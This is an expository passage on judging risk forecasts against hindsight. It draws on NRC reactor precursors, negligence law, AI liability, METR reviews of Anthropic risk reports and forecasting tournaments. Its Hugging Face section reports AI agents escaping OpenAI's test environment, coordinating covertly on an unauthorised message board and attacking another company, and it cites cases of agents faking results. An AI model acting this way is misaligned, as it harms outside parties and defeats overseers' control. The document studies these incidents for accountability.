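An event normally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, though the threshold for emergencies is higher at some plants. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a result of 1 in 10,000 makes the precursor "important" and 1 in 1,000 makes it "significant". The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

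On 10 August 2020, a storm with winds that may have reached 130 miles an hour hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The NRC's *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds* (2021) describes what followed. The storm damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources, and the reactor shut down automatically. Both emergency diesel generators were already running and took over. Debris then clogged a strainer in the water supply to one generator, and the operators bypassed the strainer. They restored outside power to the safety equipment about 25 hours after losing it, and the core was never damaged.

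The analyst set the probability of losing power to 1 and traced the routes from there to core damage. On the most likely route, both generators fail, two separate systems for pumping water into the reactor also fail, and the operators cannot restore power within 30 minutes. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For illustration, if both generators failed with probability 0.5%, the pumping systems then failed with probability 7%, and power stayed off with probability 80%, the product would be 0.028%. The NRC found about the same probability for this route, which made up 35% of the 0.08% total for all routes.

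Both generators ran throughout the emergency, but the calculation still includes the chance that they would fail. The analysts include every fault that occurred, and they do not assume that equipment which worked was certain to work. The plant's safe shutdown therefore cannot lower the estimate towards zero. Few human panels could so completely prevent knowledge of the outcome from affecting their judgement.

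The figure depends heavily on modelling choices. The plant had portable pumps and generators for emergencies, and without them the probability would have been about ten times higher, or roughly 0.8%. That would have made the event a significant precursor, with a higher figure than any on the NRC's list since 1985. The agency had little data on the reliability of portable equipment, so the analyst assumed that it fails three times as often as permanent equipment. The analyst also dropped the model's assumption that the core is damaged unless power returns within 72 hours. The published analysis lists both choices as key uncertainties, so an outsider can dispute them.

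A second analyst and a branch chief review every analysis of a potential precursor. Division managers also review any result above the threshold, and the plant's operator gets 30 days to comment. Staff can also object formally, and NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* lists one objection to the agency's initial evaluation of the storm. Duane Arnold's operator commented on the analysis and maintained in its presentation, *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power*, that the storm never affected public health or safety. That is compatible with the NRC's estimate of a 0.08% probability of core damage, since damage that unlikely will almost never occur.

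Actual accidents provide almost no check on these figures. The NRC lists seven significant precursors from June 1985 to 2002, with probabilities of core damage from 0.1% to 1%, and none between then and July 2024. These probabilities add up to an expected 0.031 damaged cores, and no core was damaged. Even if the NRC had underestimated every probability tenfold, there would have been a 73% chance of no core damage.

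The NRC's figure for Duane Arnold, 0.08%, is the probability of core damage once the storm had cut the power. A forecasting panel would also have to consider the probability of losing power, because on the morning of 10 August the operators did not know that this would happen. If the weather forecast had supported a 1% probability of losing all outside power, the operators should have put the probability of core damage by this route at 1% × 0.08%, or 8 in a million.

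NRC analysts also count faults that nobody knew about at the time. In one of their examples, a reactor shuts down safely without needing a particular cooling system. Twenty days later the system fails a test, and engineers conclude that it would not have worked during the shutdown either. The analysts include this fault because it affected how close the plant came to an accident. No operator could have allowed for it, so the result is closer to the actual chance of an accident than to the probability that was justified at the time.

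The NRC assesses blame separately. Inspectors found no violations of more than minor significance at Duane Arnold, although the 0.08% probability is eight times the level at which it rates an operator's failing "Red", its most serious rating. To rule on what the operators should have believed, the precursor analysts would have to use the storm's probability before it struck and exclude every fault discovered later.

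### Negligence and business judgment

A court hearing a negligence claim asks what the defendant should have foreseen. In the United States, a jury usually decides after each side presents the witnesses, documents and experts it has chosen. The judge can overturn a verdict that no reasonable jury could have reached, and the losing side can appeal.

The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was negligent if the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. This is now called the Hand formula. Suppose a $2 million drain would prevent a dam failure that would cost $50 million. The drain is worth building if the probability of failure is above 4%. An owner who refused to build it was negligent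 if the survey supported a probability of 10%, which makes the expected loss $5 million, but not if it supported 3%, which makes the expected loss $1.5 million.

The jury therefore needs to decide only whether the probability was above 4%. In practice, judges usually ask jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done, and few jurors calculate anything. Even a perfect verdict would be a poor substitute for a panel's number, because it could show that an engineer's estimate of 1% was too low but not whether 5% or 50% was the better forecast.

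Courts try to judge people by what they knew at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the English Court of Appeal considered a spinal anaesthetic that had paralysed two patients in 1947. Disinfectant had apparently seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks. Nobody at the hospital had known that such cracks could form, and the court found no negligence. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles", that is, with knowledge gained since.

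American federal courts also stop plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence. But a negligence claim requires an injury, so jurors always know that harm occurred, as Kamin and Rachlinski's mock jurors knew about the flood. If a jury's leak were 0.15, the rough figure from Fischhoff's results, the jury would judge a justified probability of 3% to be about 18%, and the owner who reasonably decided against the drain would lose. Another owner who ignored a 10% risk and was lucky would never face a jury. The NRC avoids this selection problem by analysing events that ended safely.

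When shareholders sue a company's directors over a decision that lost money, American courts apply the business judgment rule. They presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision would benefit the company. Unless the shareholders rebut this presumption, the court will not ask whether the risk was worth taking. In 2009, for example, a Delaware court dismissed most of a suit by Citigroup shareholders who said the bank's directors had ignored warnings about the mortgage market. If directors expected judges to punish every bad result, they might avoid ventures that are risky but profitable on average, which shareholders with money in many companies would want them to pursue.

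The rule does not protect directors who fail to inform themselves, even when the result looks good. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union agreed to sell the company for far more than its market price. The Delaware Supreme Court still found them grossly negligent because they approved the sale at a two-hour meeting without studying its terms or the company's value.

Under the business judgment rule, courts avoid hindsight bias mostly by not ruling on what probability was justified beforehand. Forecasting organisers who distrust their panel could similarly reject forecasts from people who had not read the file and score the rest on outcomes.

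### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that ordinary damages cannot make AI companies careful enough, because most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. In Noema magazine, he imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, so it has no financial reason to care whether the harm could be even larger.

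Weil wants courts to make companies pay for this risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that the company can pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable catastrophe the company had risked. He also wants strict liability, under which victims need not prove negligence. His paper *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies the need to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages as the two main gaps in current law. Under strict liability, the court could compensate victims without applying the Hand formula. But to set the punitive damages, it would still have to rule on how probable a catastrophe had been.

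Suppose a company releases an AI agent that breaks into other firms' computers and does $100 million of damage. On the release date, the evidence supported a 1% probability of an accident like this and a 1 in 100,000 probability of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The company could pay at most $50 billion.

The catastrophe had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening and would have caused $10 trillion in harm, so its expected cost was $100 million. A court can collect this only if the smaller accident happens, which had a probability of 1%. The court should therefore award $100 million / 0.01 = $10 billion in punitive damages, in addition to the $100 million in compensation.

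Suppose the company could have halved both risks by spending $20 million on safeguards. Under ordinary strict liability, its expected bill was $1 million for the smaller accident and $0.5 million for the catastrophe, since it could not pay more than $50 billion. Halving both risks would save it only $0.75 million, so the safeguards would not be worth buying. With punitive damages, the safeguards would save it about $50 million more, so it should buy them.

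The award is proportional to the probability the court finds. If the court put the probability of catastrophe at 1 in a million, the award would be $1 billion. At 1 in 10,000, it would be $100 billion, which is twice what the company could pay. Expert estimates of extinction from AI have differed by more than this factor of 100. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on such estimates is strong here, because the court's number could cost a company billions of dollars.

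Hindsight could lower the award, because the court also has to rule on the probability of the smaller accident, which the jurors know happened. A leak of 0.15 would raise their estimate from 1% to about 16% and cut the award from $10 billion to about $630 million. The accident might also frighten jurors into overestimating the probability of a catastrophe, which would raise the award, and nobody can say in advance which error would be larger.

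A more practical objection is that companies might prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the company in the example adds a filter that reduces the smaller accident's probability from 1% to 0.1% but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. If the award stays at $10 billion, expected punitive damages fall from $100 million to $10 million. If the court adjusts the award for the filter, it rises to $100 billion, which the company cannot pay. Replying to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that companies might have strong incentives to eliminate such small accidents.

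Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. His formula would give heavy weight to how closely the two are linked. This would discourage companies from buying safeguards that only hide the danger, but the court would have to estimate a third quantity. It also does nothing about an AI system that causes no accidents before the catastrophe.

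Existing law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. The punitive damages in the example are a hundred times the compensation.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung have argued that liability has limited power to address the risks of advanced AI, and should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate it properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals directly with the core policy problem. By February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026), he was combining strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance that would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Insurers would then have to estimate some of the risk before anyone knew the outcome, and would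 lose money if they underestimated it. They could not do this for the uninsurable risk, which matters most in Weil's proposal.

### Outside reviews of AI risk reports

Some AI developers now publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk, and outsiders review them. The most regular reviewer is METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the AI company Anthropic that there was a very low but not negligible risk that two of Anthropic's Claude models would act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

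Reviewers can also reject an argument without deciding what the risk was. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this, but the risk could still be very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a separate report on the same model, also assesses whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous. A panel would also need to say what the evidence did support.

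Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on misalignment on likelihoods expressed in words. For example, it calls undetected severe misalignment that affects a model generally "very unlikely", and says Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent such a model from causing a catastrophe. Readers can't multiply these likelihoods the way NRC analysts can multiply the probabilities along a route to core damage.

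Anthropic's verbal ratings still show some changes. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It left automated research at "low", but with less confidence. It also revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks after discovering a gap in its safety classifiers that had lasted eleven months. The risk had therefore been higher than Anthropic thought, but whether the earlier rating was justified depends on whether the company should have noticed the gap sooner.

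The August report covered models as they stood on 15 July 2026. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review but had not done so. METR reviewed two sections of the report anyway, with very different levels of access for each.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions during that process. Reviewers who rely only on a company's own report can find weak arguments in it, but they would have trouble finding evidence that the company left out.

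METR had much more information about automated research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the review lasted about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and included interviews with employees. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the 15 July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date.

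This comes closer to a justified-probability ruling than anything else here, because an outside group used detailed evidence to judge a stated risk level on a fixed past date. It still falls short because METR gave no probability that the models had crossed the threshold ("plausible" could mean 20% or 60%), and its reviewers had seen data from after 15 July. They were right to use these data to decide whether the models had crossed the threshold by then, but they would have to set them aside to judge whether Anthropic's claim was reasonable when the company made it.

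The threshold shows why a number would help. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, AI alone was making progress about 1.8 times as fast. That figure is too uncertain and too close to 2 for a careful reviewer to give a confident yes or no even for October, let alone July.

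Outsiders can do little to check METR's answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

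His safety argument may be right, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's reputation. Scripps News reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A reviewer that needs access again next year may hesitate to embarrass the company. METR has still found one case inadequate and concluded that a threshold had plausibly been crossed, which suggests that it criticizes companies despite this pressure. A second reviewer with the same files would be a stronger check. The NRC can publish the assumptions behind its figure for Duane Arnold, so anyone who doubts them can recalculate it.

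METR has also assessed risk without waiting for a company's own report. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. The report covers 16 February to 16 March, and these fixed dates would make it easier for a later panel to judge METR's assessment.

### The Hugging Face investigations

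In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published the results of its internal investigation, and two independent research groups published their own findings (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The independent investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, were two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to understand how the agents had behaved as they coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. They examined only events between 26 June and 13 July (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

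Both investigations were meant to establish what happened, not to judge how probable such an attack had looked before the tests began. One of the independent investigators wrote afterwards, in Planned Obsolescence, about what had surprised her and called the incident a major warning shot. Her surprise suggests she had not expected it, but does not show what probability OpenAI's evidence had supported.

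To make a ruling, a panel would need the file as it stood on 25 June, including the design of the test environment, the results of earlier tests and any previous escapes. The panel would then give the probability that agents in such a test would break into an outside company's systems. Because every suitable expert had heard about the attack by August, the organisers would also have to take the precautions described earlier for well-known events, such as leaving the outcome out of the file.

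According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants developers to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved. They could then try to repeat an incident, whereas the NRC cannot repeat the storm at Duane Arnold with a real reactor.

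Investigators could rerun the July test in a sealed simulation, provided that it was realistic and the agents did not recognise it as a simulation. Even if the agents attacked an outside target in 30 of 100 runs, the evidence OpenAI's staff had in June might have supported a probability of only 1%. In that case it would be unfair to blame them for forecasting 1%, but the investigators might well ask why nobody had run the simulation before the test.

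## AI catastrophe questions: which method fits which question

Forecasting questions about AI differ in how soon they resolve and in whether anyone will be alive to resolve them. Many questions about milestones, such as an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at a mathematics contest, resolve every year. Other questions are about rare disasters that most people would survive, such as AI systems shutting part of a country's population out of an election. A question about human extinction may stay open until 2100, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

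The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered all three. It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on catastrophic risks and superforecasters, who made up 80 of the 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their answers with others in their own group, and later exchanged arguments with the other group. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

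### Milestones

In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this result a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three tests of language models: MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU (general and professional knowledge) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

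| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The olympiad result shows that the event happened and that the experts' forecast scores better, with a Brier score of 0.84 on this question against 0.95 for the superforecasters. It does not establish what probability the evidence supported in 2022. The midpoint between the two forecasts is 5.45%, so a panel that judged 4% justified would prefer the superforecasters' figure. A panel that judged 30% justified would conclude that both groups had missed something important.

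There are arguments for either ruling. Many superforecasters thought that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, according to Peter McCluskey, a participant quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten. McCluskey thought they were wrong, but he also wrote that in 2022 he could reasonably articulate much less evidence for his view than he could a year later. A panel might therefore decide that he was right about AI but that the public evidence in 2022 still supported a low probability.

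All four results favour the experts. If they were independent, they would together favour the experts' figures by about 65 to 1. But faster progress in language models in general would have raised all four at once. If one cause explains them all, they provide little more evidence than a single result, which would favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

Results on other subjects favoured the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' forecast was again further off. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups over the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved.

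Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple algorithm that forecast no change. The institute attributes this partly to questions about improbable events that did not happen. The algorithm benefited from these questions, like the engineer who said 1% about every dam, so its good score may not last. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

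Event resolution is the better method for milestones because the answers arrive quickly and cover many subjects, and nobody has to argue about what the evidence supported. A ruling on the olympiad forecast would now be hard to trust because every competent judge knows the result. If outcome leakage is 0.15, the rough figure from the psychological experiments, a panel that would have ruled 4% without knowing the result would rule about 18%, and the experts would win.

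Organisers who want rulings on milestones should record exactly when each person forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts and forecasters. Participants forecast the length of the longest software tasks, measured in human expert time, that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. The survey was open from 20 April to 11 May, and on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. Judges would have to treat an answer given on 10 May differently from one given on 21 April, because the later forecaster could have seen that result.

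### Disasters that people would survive

Questions about disasters can have precise terms too. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about AI systems taking away people's rights by 2030. It resolves positively if, for example, AI systems in some country keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months. Another question is whether developers will have to spend more than $5 million by 2050 trying to disable an AI that has been seeking power, for instance by hacking or manipulating people.

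Organisers can resolve these questions by whether the event happened, but they will learn little about the forecasters. In the earlier example, it took about 178 separate dams to show that a 10% forecast was better than a 1% forecast. The world has only a few leading AI developers, and they use similar methods and hire from the same universities. Dividing the question by country or year would produce more results, but they would not be independent.

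Rulings are more useful here than for milestones. A panel can still meet after a disaster of this kind, and it can also rule on years in which nothing went wrong. If its rulings were as accurate as those in the dam example, a handful of cases would be enough, but it is unclear whether any panel could be that accurate. It would have some near misses to work from, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but no failure records comparable to those engineers have for dams. It could estimate the probability of each step towards a disaster separately, as the NRC does with reactor accidents.

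The tournament included a much larger type of disaster, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the tournament's co-author says that experts put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100, from any cause, at 20% and superforecasters at 9%. The absence of a catastrophe would favour the superforecasters by only 1.14 to 1, while a catastrophe would favour the experts by 2.2 to 1 but might leave nobody to score the tournament.

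### Estimates of extinction

The same experts gave a 6% probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the superforecasters gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, the figures Narayanan and Kapoor discussed. The tournament set a demanding condition for extinction, a fall in population below 5,000. Many participants argued that even a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places.

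Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very improbable events. In a survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one version of the question and about 1 in 15 million with another. The versions differed in whether people answered in percentages or odds, and in which example probabilities they saw first. Experienced forecasters are probably less sensitive to wording than the public, but nobody knows how much less.

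The organisers scored forecasts for dates up to 2030 against outcomes. For later dates, they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant gave her own probability and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Her score depended on those predictions, so she had no reason to move her own figure towards the crowd's. She also earned nothing directly for making her own figure accurate, though she could win a prize for a good written explanation.

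Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risks. Among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at it, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 0.088%. This would be evidence for low estimates if people who are better at predicting opinions are also better at predicting extinction, which nobody can check. The superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters' answers. They are a fairly small community that has discussed forecasts for years, so they may have already known their colleagues' views.

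Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that people strongly concerned about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. The concerned group's own forecasts were especially extreme for distant dates but not for near ones. The researchers suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming their views, and did so more freely when there was less risk of embarrassment. That may partly explain the pattern, but someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable than people should also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

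Neither group persuaded the other much during four months of discussion. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, and other participants complained that many people made little effort. In April and May 2023, the institute therefore ran a smaller project, an adversarial collaboration, with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the 11 concerned participants were all experts. They read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

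The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of that change had nothing to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40% when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including large falls in population or human wellbeing. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. A panel ruling on "the risk from AI" would need to use the forecaster's deadline and list of harms, because changing them could raise a sceptic's figure from 0.12% to 30%.

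The collaboration's definition of an existential catastrophe also shows how poorly judging by outcome suits these questions. It covered extinction and collapses such as the human population staying below a million for at least a million years. If such a collapse began in 2090, the survivors could not confirm that the question had resolved, because that would take a million years.

### What survival would show

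Suppose humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe. The sceptics gave this a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group gave it 80%, so survival would favour the sceptics by a factor of only about 1.25. Someone who had found the groups equally credible should then favour the sceptics by about 56 to 44. With the tournament's median catastrophe probabilities of 0.38% and 3%, the factor would be 1.03. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point, and adds that the participants were smart enough to realise it. One could object that survivors could not have observed anything else, so their survival is not evidence. The factor would then be 1, and waiting until 2100 would be even less informative.

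Scoring on outcomes also gives forecasters an incentive to understate the risk of extinction. Someone who correctly predicts extinction cannot receive a prize or recognition. She can be paid only if humanity survives, and then a Brier score penalises her by the square of the probability she gave to extinction. Her best report is therefore 0%, even if she believes the risk is 20%. The Brier score is proper only when organisers can pay forecasters after either outcome.

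According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the tournament's prize money was for things other than predicting extinction, such as persuasive arguments, predictions of smaller events that might lead to extinction, and predictions of what others would say. For predictions of extinction itself, the organisers mostly relied on people with good track records to be honest.

Prepaid bets solve the payment problem by giving the pessimist her money in advance, so she can spend it before any catastrophe. The sceptic pays her $100 today, and she or her heirs pay back a larger sum if humanity survives to 2100. If she puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, she should accept any repayment below $125, since she sees only an 80% chance of having to make it. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% should accept any repayment above $100.12. If they agree on $110, both expect to gain.

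Interest makes such a bet hard to interpret. If both people could earn 2% a year elsewhere, the acceptable repayments on $100 paid in 2023 would run from about $460 to $574. A sceptic who could earn 2.5% would want at least $670. Over 77 years, a 20% risk adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the annual interest rate that the pessimist should accept, so a small disagreement about interest rates could hide the whole disagreement about AI. The sceptic must also trust the pessimist's family to pay. Prepaid bets work better for shorter periods, because a 10% risk within five years would add about 2 points a year.

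The same idea can make a Brier score proper again. The following scheme, like the other calculations about survival here, is this reference's own. If a forecaster reports a probability y of extinction, the organisers pay her

- $100 × (2y − y²) immediately;
- a further $100 × (1 − 2y) if humanity survives.

A forecaster who says 20% gets $36 now and $60 later, while one who says 0% gets nothing now and $100 later. If she believes 20%, she expects $36 + 0.8 × $60 = $84 from saying so and 0.8 × $100 = $80 from saying 0%. In general, if she believes p and says y, she expects $100 × (1 − p + 2py − y²), which is highest when y equals p. The organisers would have to add interest to the later payment, and few people will work hard for money that will be paid after they die. The scheme removes the reason to lie, but it doesn't make survival more informative.

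### Panels that sit only if humanity survives

A panel can rule on the justified probability without an outcome, but a panel can sit in 2100 only if humanity has survived. In the earlier model of outcome leakage, the ruling is (1 − w)θ + wω, where θ is the justified probability, ω is the outcome and w is the strength of the leak. On ordinary questions, the errors from leakage cancel on average. On extinction questions they don't, because the outcome is 0 whenever a panel sits, so every ruling is (1 − w)θ.

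If a forecaster believes the risk is 10% and expects the panel to read the evidence as she does, her best report is (1 − w) × 10%, where w is the leak. That is 8.5% if the leak is 0.15 and 5% if it is 0.5. A strong leak could also reverse the ranking of the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. If the evidence really supported 20%, a panel with a leak of 0.5 would rule 10%, which is slightly closer to the sceptics' 0.12% than to 20%. If organisers had measured the leak on other questions, they could correct each ruling by dividing it by (1 − w).

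Disasters that might stop the panel from meeting fall between those that never would and those that always would. Suppose the justified probability is 10% and the leak, the weight a ruling gives to what actually happened, is 0.5. If panels meet after every quiet period but after only half of the disasters, their average ruling is 7.6%.

Selection matters even without hindsight bias. Suppose a rational judge in 2100 thinks the evidence was equally likely to have supported a risk of 20% or 0.2%. Before considering the outcome, she would rule 10.1%. Survival was 80% probable on the first reading and 99.8% probable on the second, so her confidence in the first reading should fall from 50% to 44.5%, and her ruling to 9.0%. Hedden defends this kind of shift, which in this case can only be downward. It would lead an honest forecaster to lower her report by about one percentage point, much less than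 a leak of 0.5 would.

Isaac King has posed a question of this type, *If humanity survives to 2100*, on Manifold, a website where people trade on questions using play money. Under its terms, he will poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals, superintelligences and anyone else in 2100 who could reasonably count as an expert. He will ask what probability it was correct to assign in 2023 to smarter-than-human AI causing human extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. Humanity here includes any non-biological successors that people voluntarily became. In September 2025, the market stood at 38%.

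That figure is an estimate of what experts will think in a world where people survived, not a 38% risk of extinction. If traders expected a leak of 0.15, a price of 38% would correspond to a justified probability of about 45%. But the market is small and pays play money in 2100, so traders have little reason to correct a bad price, and it would be unwise to read anything precise into the figure.

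One trader predicted enormous hindsight bias and argued that if advanced AI always led to doom, the poll could take place only in a world without advanced AI, where only "lowly biased human" experts would answer. Another replied that few people think a non-genocidal AI is impossible, and that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without enormous hindsight bias. The second trader is right that superintelligent experts might exist in 2100, but only in worlds where somebody built such systems and people survived them, so these experts too would be judging after a success.

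A third trader asked what would happen if King were dead, and was told that whoever was in charge should run the poll as closely as possible to the way King would have. The terms don't specify how to combine the experts' answers. If half say 1% and half say 80%, the median could be almost anything in between. The terms also don't specify whether the experts may use theories of AI that nobody had in 2023. A superintelligence that understood exactly how such systems behave might call 0.01% correct, but that figure would be closer to the chance than to the justified probability.

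A panel could rule within a few years, rather than in 2100, on what probability of extinction by 2100 the evidence of October 2022 supported. Survival for a few years is weak evidence on any view, so the selection effect nearly disappears. However, later news would influence the ruling. Astral Codex Ten reports that Metaculus estimates of AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later. If those figures matched the evidence, a panel in 2023 that moved 30% of the way towards the newer one would have ruled 8.7% instead of 6%. That ruling would have been too high, but a forecaster in 2022 could not have predicted whether the news would raise or lower the estimate, so she would have had no reason to report anything except her belief.

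### Asking experts whether something has happened

For some questions about AI, a panel decides whether an event occurred, which is much easier than judging what probability was justified beforehand. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a system must be on the market and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour to run.

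The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the probability at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median forecast for the year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Panelists decide the answer by judging whether the event happened, as Metaculus's Resolution Council does, so hindsight bias is not a concern.

Such a panel can still be unreliable. New members might have higher standards, or might hesitate to call anything AGI. A footnote in the institute's report describes the standard as outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical tasks, which is stricter than the 90th percentile. Panelists who remembered different versions could disagree about the same system. For a similar question, the 2022 tournament relied on a single judge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Superforecasters gave a 1% probability that he would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts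 gave 9%.

A forecast of what a panel will say is not always a probability of the event. Another LEAP question was about what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI as the best description of 2030. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that someone nearly certain that 30% of panelists will choose slow progress would answer 30%. That answer would not mean that slow progress had a 30% chance. Organisers could avoid this confusion by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will choose each description.

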